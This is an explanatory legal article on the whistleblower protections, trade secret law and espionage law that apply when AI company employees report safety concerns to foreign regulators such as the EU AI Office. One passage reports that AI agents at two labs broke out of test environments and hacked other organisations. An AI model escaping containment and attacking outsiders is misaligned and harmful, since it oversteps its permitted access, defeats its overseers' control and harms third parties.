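# Legal Exposure of AI Employees Who Report Safety Concerns to Foreign Regulators

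## What does reporting a safety concern abroad involve?

People who work at AI companies sometimes learn of a danger or a breach of law that nobody outside the company can see. For example, a model may have failed a test before release, or the company may have skipped the test. Telling a public authority about such a problem is a safety report, and most laws call the person who makes it a whistleblower. The authority is usually in the same country as the company. But most of the companies that build the most capable models are American and sell their products across much of the world, and some of the authorities with real power over those products, or real skill at testing them, are in Europe. An employee in California may have good reason to write to an office in Brussels or London. She may then have to deal with trade secret law, export controls, national security law and employment law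 at the same time, and legislators wrote most whistleblower protections with domestic authorities in mind.

### Who reports, and to whom

The person reporting a concern need not be a current employee. Contractors often see the same material as staff, and former staff still know what they learned on the job. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who may use the European Union's channel for reports about AI companies.

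*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in its cases worked for the organisation at fault. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and only 13% sought anonymity. The sample is small, and whistleblowers who stay anonymous are unlikely to become case studies, so the retaliation figure may be too high for whistleblowers in general. It is still high enough to justify planning for retaliation before reporting.

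Few people report first to an authority, let alone a foreign one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, then try an official channel, and go to the press or legislators only when that fails.

A report abroad can go to a foreign regulator or a foreign evaluator. A regulator is a public authority of another country, or of the EU, with power to enforce rules on AI companies. If it believes a report, it can order the company to address the concern. The main example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. An evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a public body that tests AI models but has no enforcement power. It can run its own tests and pass on what it finds, but it relies on others to act on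 the findings.

### Why go abroad

One reason to report abroad is that the danger may break a foreign law but no domestic one. In June 2025, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues wrote in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that the United States had no law specifically governing the development of dangerous AI, and no federal whistleblower law for AI employees like those covering aviation, nuclear power or mining. Most states forbid companies to fire people for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have expected the employee to name a specific statute that the employer broke. An employee who saw something alarming but legal therefore had little legal protection, a complaint that thirteen current and former AI employees had already made in a 2024 open letter.

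California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires transparency from frontier developers and gives their staff some whistleblower protection. Transformer notes that the law defines "employees" more narrowly than a bill Newsom vetoed the year before, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects.

European law requires more of the companies. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is established in the Union or in a third country. So a company that skips a test in San Francisco can breach European law, even if no American statute required the test.

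A foreign regulator may have the power to investigate and fine an AI company. The EU's AI Office, for example, began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), lists the office's powers: it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

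The Commission has begun with the mildest of these. In October 2026 it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

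AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) suggests that a Californian might also choose the AI Office for its confidentiality rules, specialist knowledge and ability to enforce. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and advised the office on the channel, so it is not a neutral source. It also said at the time that the enforcement was still unproven. Its comparison with American practice is still useful, because reporting across borders is ordinary in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accepts tips from anywhere, and in 2021 about a fifth of its whistleblower awards went to people outside the United States. For an evaluator, expertise is most of the attraction, since an employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming may want to ask people who test such models for a living.

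A concern reported abroad may still fall outside the law. The AI Act exempts research activities, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubted in October whether it covered the summer's break-outs, since both happened during testing. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. An employee who reports a problem inside the laboratory to Brussels could find that the office has no jurisdiction over it.

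### Immunity, retaliation protection and confidentiality

People who say a whistleblower "is protected" may mean any of three things, and confusing them causes much of the trouble in this area.

Immunity means that nobody can sue or prosecute a person under a given law for a given disclosure. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code (2021) gives immunity under "any Federal or State trade secret law" for confidential disclosures to federal, state or local government officials and to attorneys. For example, a researcher is immune under trade secret law if she gives a trade secret in confidence to a California official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The section gives no immunity under export control law or any other body of law.

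Retaliation protection forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting. For example, if an engineer in Berlin reports a breach of the AI Act and her employer dismisses her, a court can give her the job back. The main European source of this protection is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, and a sentence of the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends it to reports of breaches of the Act. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, have written a guide to the directive. Once an employee has reported, they explain, the employer has to show that a dismissal or demotion had nothing to do with the report. If it cannot, the employee can get reinstatement and back pay. She is protected even if she was wrong, so long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. This protection restricts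 only her employer, so it does not stop a prosecutor from charging her.

A promise of confidentiality commits the recipient not to reveal the reporter's identity. For example, the AI Office might tell nobody which contractor wrote to it, but the contractor's company could still work it out from its own download logs. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* offers an anonymous inbox, where the office can ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's name, and commits the office to a high standard of confidentiality. Such a promise makes the reporter less likely to be identified, but it doesn't affect whether the report was lawful. Pingen points out that confidentiality was the European channel's main safeguard until August 2026, because the directive did not expressly cover the AI Act before then.

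One law can contain more than one of these protections. The Whistleblower Directive mostly protects against retaliation, but it also permits a person to disclose a trade secret when doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest, which comes close to an immunity. It therefore helps to check whether each protection restrains a court, an employer, or only the office that receives the report.

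### A researcher in San Francisco

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to follow, and the later sections come back to it. A researcher in San Francisco works for an American AI company that has released a general-purpose model in Europe. The model is powerful enough to fall into the AI Act's class of models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do harm on a large scale. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* obliges the provider of such a model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks the model could pose in the Union. The researcher learns that her employer ran some tests of its own and released the model without ever doing the risk evaluation. She considers sending the AI Office one or more of four things:

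- A: a plain statement that the company released the model without the evaluation
- B: the internal test report, with what the company did test and what it found
- C: the training methods and code
- D: the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself, with which anyone who has enough hardware can run a copy

The four items differ in how much technical detail they reveal about how the system is built, trained, tested or secured. Item A reveals almost none. Item B is harder to place because a test report is likely to describe both a company's safety processes and their results. Wilson and colleagues think the processes might count as trade secrets if they give the company a competitive edge, while the results, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would most want items C and D.

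The AI Office also needs these items least. The researcher is complaining that an evaluation never took place, and code or weights would do little to prove that. The office has the power to demand documents and model access from the company, so a credible version of A may be enough to prompt a request. Her legal risk rises quickly from A to D, but what she sends hardly becomes more useful after B.

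I would call her case easy on the European side if the model were certain to belong in the systemic-risk class. If it does belong there, the Act explicitly imposes the duty the company neglected. The company has released the model on the EU market, and the research exemption does not apply.

The employee's legal position changes if she is a foreign national working in San Francisco. Her right to stay in the United States may depend on her job, which makes dismissal much worse. American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Her position is different again if she works for the same company in London under a British contract. British employment law then replaces Californian law, but the secrets she knows still belong to an American company.

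### One message, several countries' laws

Suppose she sends item B from San Francisco. The information belongs to an American company, the recipient is an EU body in Brussels, and the breach she describes is a breach of EU law, so several sets of rules can apply to the same email. American law determines whether she has disclosed a trade secret or exported controlled technology, and Californian law will probably govern her employment. EU law determines whether the company broke the AI Act and how the office must treat her name. Protection under one legal system does not bind the others. The EU can forbid retaliation in workplaces that its law governs, but it cannot stop an American prosecutor from charging her, and an American immunity would not oblige a British court to dismiss a claim for breach of confidence. AIWI says that a California-based employee can use the European channel but will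 get no European protection against retaliation. That protection depends on the law that governs the working relationship, and Koivula and Koch note that citizenship is irrelevant. The directive would cover an American working in San Francisco on a French contract, but not a French citizen working there on a Californian one.

### Has anyone been prosecuted?

As of December 2026, no AI employee is publicly known to have been prosecuted for reporting to a foreign regulator. This is limited reassurance, because prosecutors have had little time and perhaps few reports to consider. The AI Office opened its reporting channel only in November 2025 and gained its enforcement powers nine months later. Sealed charges and threats that ended in private settlements would not be publicly known either.

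The publicly known criminal cases involve conduct other than reporting safety concerns abroad. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. In the best-known case, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account while setting up his own technology company in China. He faces up to 15 years in prison on each espionage count,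 and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

Ding was not reporting a danger to anyone, so his case is weak evidence of how a prosecutor would treat item A. But economic espionage is the crime of taking or passing on a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, and a foreign regulator appears to be part of a foreign government. A researcher who sends a foreign regulator her employer's code would need a stronger defense to that charge than her good intentions.

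## Which foreign bodies accept reports, and what do they promise?

The EU AI Office is the foreign regulator best prepared to receive reports from AI employees. On 24 November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool, which AIWI describes as the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known foreign evaluator, has no special status under whistleblowing law, so a British employee who reports to it must meet the same legal conditions as one who writes to a newspaper.

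### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

Anyone with a professional connection to an AI provider may use the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act, regardless of nationality or place of work. This includes former employees, according to the Commission's FAQ, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

*Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, sets out what people may report to the EU's AI Office. The tool covers the makers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that the office supervises directly, which are mainly systems that a developer builds on its own model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office also welcomes reports of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. However, the Whistleblower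 Directive protects people who report breaches of law, so an engineer who reports something alarming but legal may have no legal protection, even if the office considers the report carefully.

A reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells her what it has done. These replies arrive through the secure inbox, so an anonymous reporter gets the same answers as a named one. AIWI adds that three dedicated staff members receive every report, and that the office refers cases outside its remit to the right national channel.

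The office also promises not to share identifying information with third parties without the reporter's consent. AIWI says the office accepted this rule voluntarily, since EU law imposes it only on national authorities. The rule comes from Article 16 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive. Under the same article, an authority may reveal a name without consent if EU or national law requires it in an investigation or court case, for example to let the accused company defend itself. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing. A reporter who gives the AI Office her name would be safer assuming that its promise has the same limit.

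In cases about AI systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives a company under investigation access to the office's file on negotiated terms. The company has no right to confidential information in the file, but the office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The Commission has also failed to protect an informant's identity before, in the case of Stanley Adams in the 1970s. An anonymous report avoids most of the risk of disclosure, because the office never receives the informant's name.

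An insider needs to use the right form, because the office also runs a separate complaints tool for the general public. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* warns that complainants must identify themselves. That tool accepts complaints only about AI systems, not general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes another channel, for companies that build products on someone else's model.

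A person outside the EU can use the inbox and gets confidentiality and feedback, but not the EU's protection against retaliation. AIWI says this, as does *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* by Blueprint for Free Speech, a charity that supports whistleblowers. AIWI adds that an American may qualify for protection through the SEC's whistleblower program if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. She would have to report to the SEC separately, but writing to the EU does not automatically forfeit that protection.

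As of December 2026, there is no public account of anyone using the tool. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a blog post from a company that sells AI certificates, found no published figures on its use as of early 2026. For comparison, it gives 20 reports in 2024 for the Commission's digital markets channel and about 100 messages a year for its antitrust channel. If those numbers are right, a few dozen reports a year would be normal. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but nothing public connects them to an insider's report. The lack of public accounts is only weak evidence that nobody uses the tool, since a confidential channel that worked well would produce none either.

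### Who qualifies under the Whistleblower Directive

The office's promise of confidentiality is a policy. For people whose work falls under EU law, the European Union's directive adds legal rights.

To qualify, a person must have learned the information through work. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers people who have left the job and applicants who learned something during recruitment. Protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, and to anyone who helps the reporter in confidence. Koivula and Koch point out that such a helper must be a natural person. A support organisation that helps to draft the report therefore has no protection.

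The report must concern a breach of the EU laws that the directive covers. Conduct that follows the letter of those laws can still be a breach if it defeats their purpose. The reporter may act on a reasonable suspicion, including that a breach is very likely to happen or that someone has tried to conceal one. For AI staff, the hard question is usually whether the AI Act applies at all. Its research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, so a company that tests an unreleased system on real customers may already have duties under the Act.

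When she reports, she also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. She keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong about either. It is disputed whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, so a lawyer's written opinion that it does would help an engineer who reports a dangerous one show that her belief was reasonable. Anyone who knowingly reports something false has no protection and faces penalties.

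A reporter may go straight to an authority without telling her employer first. For a breach by the maker of a general-purpose model, the AI Office is the body that can act, and Article 6(4) formally protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, still expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, since they can refer a case to Brussels themselves. Germany's Federal Office of Justice advises people about reprisals before they report, whereas Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote. Some national authorities refuse anonymous reports.

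The directive does not cover reports to authorities outside the EU. It protects internal reports, reports to national authorities of the member states, reports to EU bodies and, under strict conditions, public disclosure, which it defines as making information available in the public domain. A confidential report from an engineer in Berlin to the AI Security Institute in London fits none of these categories. She might have been better protected if she had gone to the press, which the directive allows if an authority took no appropriate action within its deadline, or if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent.

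### What the directive lets a person disclose

A person who qualifies is protected against many kinds of reprisal, including dismissal, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry, and threats of reprisal. An employer cannot remove these rights by contract, even through an arbitration clause. This matters because AI companies' secrecy agreements are often broad.

Under Article 21(2) of the directive, the reporter also "shall not incur liability of any kind" for her report, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. If her employer sues her for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets, she can rely on the report to seek dismissal.

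How much an employee can safely send depends on whether each item is "necessary" to reveal the breach. If the researcher in the worked example had a colleague on a German contract with the same four items, item A, the plain statement that the company released the model without the risk evaluation, would clearly pass this test. Item B, the internal test report, would probably pass too, because it shows which tests the company ran and lets the office see what is missing. Items C and D, the code and the weights, would almost certainly fail, since neither is needed to show that the evaluation never took place. Under Article 21(4), ordinary law still governs unnecessary disclosures.

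She is not liable for acquiring the material unless acquiring it was a crime in itself. The rule probably protects her if she copied a report she already had permission to open, but national criminal law applies as usual if she broke into a colleague's account to get it.

This protection does not cover classified information. Article 3(3) leaves the law on classified information unchanged, and Article 21(2) removes liability only within that limit. A member state can therefore prosecute someone for disclosing classified material even if it reveals a breach of the AI Act. Most AI safety work involves nothing classified, but a company that builds models for a defense ministry may put safety findings and classified information in the same document.

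EU law has a second defense for disclosing trade secrets. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires courts to reject a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, and acted to protect the general public interest. This exception is broader than the Whistleblower Directive because misconduct can be enough without a breach of one of the listed laws, and the recipient need not be an EU authority. The Berlin engineer who wrote to London could try to use it, but it only defeats civil claims under the Trade Secrets Directive, so it would not save her job or stop a prosecution.

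Under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive, a disclosure is lawful if EU or national law allows it. The Whistleblower Directive places reports that meet its conditions in that category, so the reporter does not have to prove separately that she acted for the public interest.

### Did protection for AI Act reports begin on time?

At the end of 2024, the Whistleblower Directive's list of EU laws still did not include the AI Act. Protection therefore depends on Article 87 of the AI Act, and the Commission told insiders to expect this protection to start on 2 August 2026.

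Protection for AI Act reports almost certainly began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Less than a month earlier, the EU amended the Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its rules, but the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95 and so leave the whistleblower provision, Article 87, unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as applying to the obligations for high-risk AI systems, some of which now start on 2 December 2027.

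A company that ignores a postponed high-risk obligation is not yet breaking the law, so an employee may have no breach to report. The delay does not affect the researcher in San Francisco, because her complaint concerns the duties of general-purpose model providers.

People who reported before August 2026 are in a weaker position. In the FAQ that Creatives Unite quotes, the Commission told them they had no legal protection against retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a suspected breach of the AI Act. AIWI argued at the time that the directive already covered the Act because the Act is a product safety law. Someone who wrote to the office in the spring of 2026 may now need that argument to succeed.

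A reporter's rights also depend on where in the EU she works, because each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Koivula and Koch report that all had done so by July 2025, at least on paper, but that a 2024 Commission review found several national laws deficient in scope or in protection against retaliation. They also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their lists of covered laws. An employee in such a country could cite Article 87, but she might have to persuade a court that it overrides the outdated list. It would be better to ask a local lawyer about this before reporting.

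### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with the companies that make them. An insider's report could help its staff learn what to test for. But the Institute depends on companies for access, so it may be reluctant to confront one of them with a leaked document.

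The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added Britain's whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a certain kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger category is useful to AI staff because it applies even when no law forbids the danger. British law is broader than the EU directive on this point.

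UK law strictly limits who can receive a protected report. A worker can most easily report to her employer or a legal adviser. She can also report to a "prescribed person", a body or official that ministers have listed for specified subjects. The Information Commissioner, for example, is listed for data protection. To be protected when she reports to a prescribed person, she must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that person's subjects and that her information is substantially true. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for subjects already listed for others.

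The AI Security Institute was not on the list in 2025, and no listed body was specifically responsible for testing frontier models. Although the Institute is part of a ministry, staff at a private AI company cannot use the Act's separate route for telling a government minister. That route is open only to people whose employer is a ministerial appointee or a body with members appointed by ministers.

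That leaves the rules for all other recipients, newspapers included. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, she must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must normally satisfy one further condition:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing
- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person
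- no prescribed person exists for the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer will conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells it

If the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, she does not have to meet any of the three conditions. Employment tribunals consider who received the report when they decide what was reasonable, and a confidential letter to government experts ought to seem more reasonable than an interview with a journalist. But she would find out whether she was protected only after she had sent the letter and lost her job.

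A report from London to the EU AI Office must meet the same conditions, because the AI Office is not a prescribed person either. The content of the report is less of a problem, since British law counts a breach of another country's law as wrongdoing, and a missing AI Act evaluation qualifies. An employee in Berlin could report to the AI Office without first raising the problem inside the company. But an employee in London who raises it internally first, and writes to the AI Office only if nothing happens, satisfies the first condition on the list and is in a much stronger position.

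A disclosure also does not qualify for whistleblower protection if the worker commits a crime by making it. For example, a worker who breaks an official secrets law by sending a document abroad loses that protection and faces prosecution.

### What no recipient can promise

The AI Office can control what its staff do with a report, but not what a court in the reporter's own country does. An American judge hearing a trade secret claim or a criminal charge has no duty to consider whether the disclosure was necessary under Article 21.

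This makes item A, sent through the tool without her name, by far the most attractive choice for the researcher in San Francisco. Item B would make her report more convincing, but the argument that protects her German colleague would help her little in California. She would probably lose with items C and D even in Berlin.

Sending the same items to London would not protect her any better. British tribunals generally require a strong connection between the job and Great Britain, and a job in California with an American company has none. The Institute could offer to keep her name confidential, but it cannot make the company run the missing evaluation.

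Her position is less clear if the company sues her in Europe, perhaps through a subsidiary in Dublin. Article 4 of the directive does not specify where a reporter must work, so she could argue that an Irish court should apply the directive's protection to her. She should not count on winning, because Koivula and Koch's view that EU law must govern the working relationship would defeat that argument.

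An employer may learn that an employee reported to the AI Office even if the office keeps its promise of confidentiality. If the employer suspects her and sues in the United States, the court can order her to hand over her own copies of what she sent and to answer questions under oath.

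## How does US trade secret law treat a report to a foreign regulator?

The whistleblower immunity in US trade secret law almost certainly does not protect a researcher who sends her employer's trade secrets directly to an EU regulator. Her liability then depends on what the two federal trade secret crimes require and on the test for a civil suit, which is easier to meet.

### Theft and economic espionage

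Congress created both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Their current wording is in the U.S. Code section titled *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it. A person can commit either crime by copying, downloading, sending or communicating a trade secret without authorization. Attempting or conspiring to commit either one is also a crime.

Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, carries up to 10 years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly and that she also:

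- intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner
- intended or knew that the offense would injure the owner

The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, as the secrets behind a released model do.

A safety report does not fit this crime well. The researcher probably knows that her report will hurt the company, because it could lead to a fine. But a regulator does not sell models, so it is hard to see whom she meant to benefit economically. A prosecutor could argue that the fine would benefit a public budget, but that argument is weak because the company would owe the money for its own breach, not because anyone had exploited its secret. The charge would be much stronger if she were also negotiating for a job with a competitor.

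Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Neither of the requirements listed above applies, so a prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant knowingly took or passed on a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. Although this is the more serious crime, it is easier to prove against someone who writes to a foreign authority.

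The EU's AI Office probably counts as a foreign instrumentality, although the EU is not a country and a defense lawyer could argue that no single government controls the office. The Congressional Record's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) defines the term to include any agency or institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Under federal law, a singular noun in a statute normally includes the plural, so joint control by 27 governments may be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute is clearly part of a foreign government because it sits inside a ministry.

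### Does a regulator "benefit" from a safety report?

No court is known to have decided whether an employee who helps a foreign government enforce its law "benefits" that government under section 1831. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The best support for a broad reading is *United States v. Zheng* (2024), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, hid turbine designs inside a picture and emailed it to himself while he was building two turbine companies in China. He argued that section 1831 applies only where a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the spying. The court disagreed, because the statute mentions the government only as the recipient of the benefit, and wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited". It also held that the benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational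 as well as economic, and quoted a dictionary that defines "benefit" as "to be useful or profitable to". A report that lets the AI Office open a case would be useful to it in this sense.

The researcher's motive would not exempt her from section 1831. Knowledge is enough, and she can act purely to protect the public while knowing that a foreign government will find her report useful. Zheng said he had meant to enrich himself, and the court replied that a person can intend to benefit both himself and someone else.

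The 1996 Act also contained an exception for people who reported a suspected violation of law to an American authority with power over that violation. Congress probably included the exception because telling a regulator about a violation could otherwise be an offense, and it did not extend the exception to foreign authorities.

On the narrow reading, the benefits Congress listed (economic, strategic, tactical and reputational) are all advantages that one state gains over others by obtaining a secret. A regulator that makes a company obey the rules of the market it sells in gains no such advantage. The AI Office can already demand the same documents from the company, so a leaked test report gives it little that it could not have demanded. The Senate managers of the 1996 bill also wrote that prosecutors should keep the section's principal purpose in mind and not use it against foreign corporations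 without evidence of government-backed intelligence activity. The Second Circuit treated this passage as advice to prosecutors about foreign companies, but it is still evidence that the bill's sponsors were thinking of spies.

The broad reading is closer to the text, and a careful lawyer would plan for it. But it is much more convincing when an employee sends a regulator training code than when she sends proof of a breach, because the code gives the government technology, which is what Congress was worried about, while the proof gives it a case against a company. An evaluator such as the AI Security Institute enforces nothing, so an insider's technical disclosure would instead give it a better understanding of how frontier models work. A prosecutor could easily call that a strategic benefit to Britain.

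Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to get approval from the head of the department's National Security Division before they charge anyone under section 1831. This makes a prosecution over an honest report to an allied regulator unlikely, but it gives the employee no enforceable right.

The jury in *Zheng* convicted the defendant only of conspiracy, for which the information need not be a trade secret as long as the defendant believed it was. Two colleagues who agree to send Brussels a document they believe to be secret could therefore be guilty even if they are wrong about it. The court also said that jurors may infer guilty knowledge from efforts to conceal, such as encrypting files or telling a partner to delete them. An employee who uses the AI Office's anonymous inbox can reasonably cite fear of retaliation, but she would find it harder to explain renaming files to get them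 past her employer's security software.

### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding is the closest thing to a test of how section 1831 applies to AI secrets. In August the judge threw out the January 2026 verdict on all seven espionage counts.

Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 until the following spring, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. Soon after the uploads began, an early-stage Chinese company discussed making him its chief technology officer. He spent the winter in China meeting investors, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company. According to the US Department of Justice, he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai in late 2023, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the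 files to his own computer.

Ding's lawyers tried to have the case dismissed on the same ground as Zheng. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria refused, and agreed that a benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he required prosecutors to show a benefit to the Chinese state, not just to "China as a country", a limit that could matter to whistleblowers. He already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government, since Ding could simply have been taking an opportunity it offered.

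Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all counts. At a hearing in May, the judge doubted that the December downloads were theft, since Ding already had the files and was only moving them to a different medium. This was a problem for the prosecution because its best evidence that Ding was interested in working with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads had ended. In June the judge upheld the theft convictions and postponed the question of foreign benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company. Courthouse News reports that at another hearing the judge told prosecutors they had never linked the interest in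 state bodies to the theft.

The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. He held that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge reasoned that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. In the judge's view, Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. The theft convictions stood, and each carries a maximum of 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

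Ding's sentence was far below those maximums. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September he received one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, also gives a prison term of nearly a year. According to MLex, the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, while his appeal was pending. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the network consists of five Chinese entities.

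Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts should give a whistleblower little comfort. He was acquitted because prosecutors could not connect his thefts to a government, whereas a researcher who uploads a file to the AI Office's inbox makes that connection herself, in writing. It would not help her that she had obtained the file months earlier for ordinary work, because sending a secret is one of the acts that section 1831 forbids. Adams and Brown (2026), two practising lawyers, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of foreign benefit, but neither is likely to be in doubt when somebody makes a deliberate report.

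The judge's distinction between a state and its country is more useful to her. If the main result of her report is that people in Europe use a safer product, she can argue that the benefit went to the public and not to a government. She could not count on this argument, because it relies on one trial judge's remark in a different kind of case.

### What the immunity covers

Congress added the immunity in section 1833(b) in 2016. It protects "an individual", which includes contractors and former staff. Nearly every phrase in the provision matters to someone considering a report abroad.

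The disclosure must go "in confidence" to a "Federal, State, or local government official" or to an attorney. A foreign official is none of these. Congress wrote "foreign government" elsewhere in the same chapter when it meant one, so a court is very unlikely to read "local" as including local governments abroad.

The words "either directly or indirectly" let a report reach an American official through someone else, such as a colleague or a support organisation. The researcher would probably fail if she argued that her report to the AI Office in Brussels was an indirect report to an American official. The AI Office has no duty to pass her report to anyone in the United States, and she wrote to the office because she wanted it to act.

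The immunity applies only if the employee discloses the trade secret "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who also wants leverage in a severance negotiation, or who plans to give the same documents to a journalist, risks losing it. Because investigating counts, the immunity also covers someone who is unsure whether a law has been broken and asks a lawyer to find out.

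It is less clear whether the "law" can be a foreign one, as when the researcher gives the test report to a California official and complains only of a breach of the AI Act. The text supports her reading, because the same sentence refers to "Federal or State trade secret law", so Congress could have limited the word here too and did not. The 1996 exception covered a report only if the receiving authority had lawful power over the violation, and the 2016 amendment removed that condition. But American courts tend to assume that Congress legislates about domestic matters. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a law about people convicted "in any court" covered only convictions in American courts. She can avoid most of the problem by also reporting a domestic violation. If the company published a false account of its safety testing, for example, it may have violated California's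 SB 53 or securities law.

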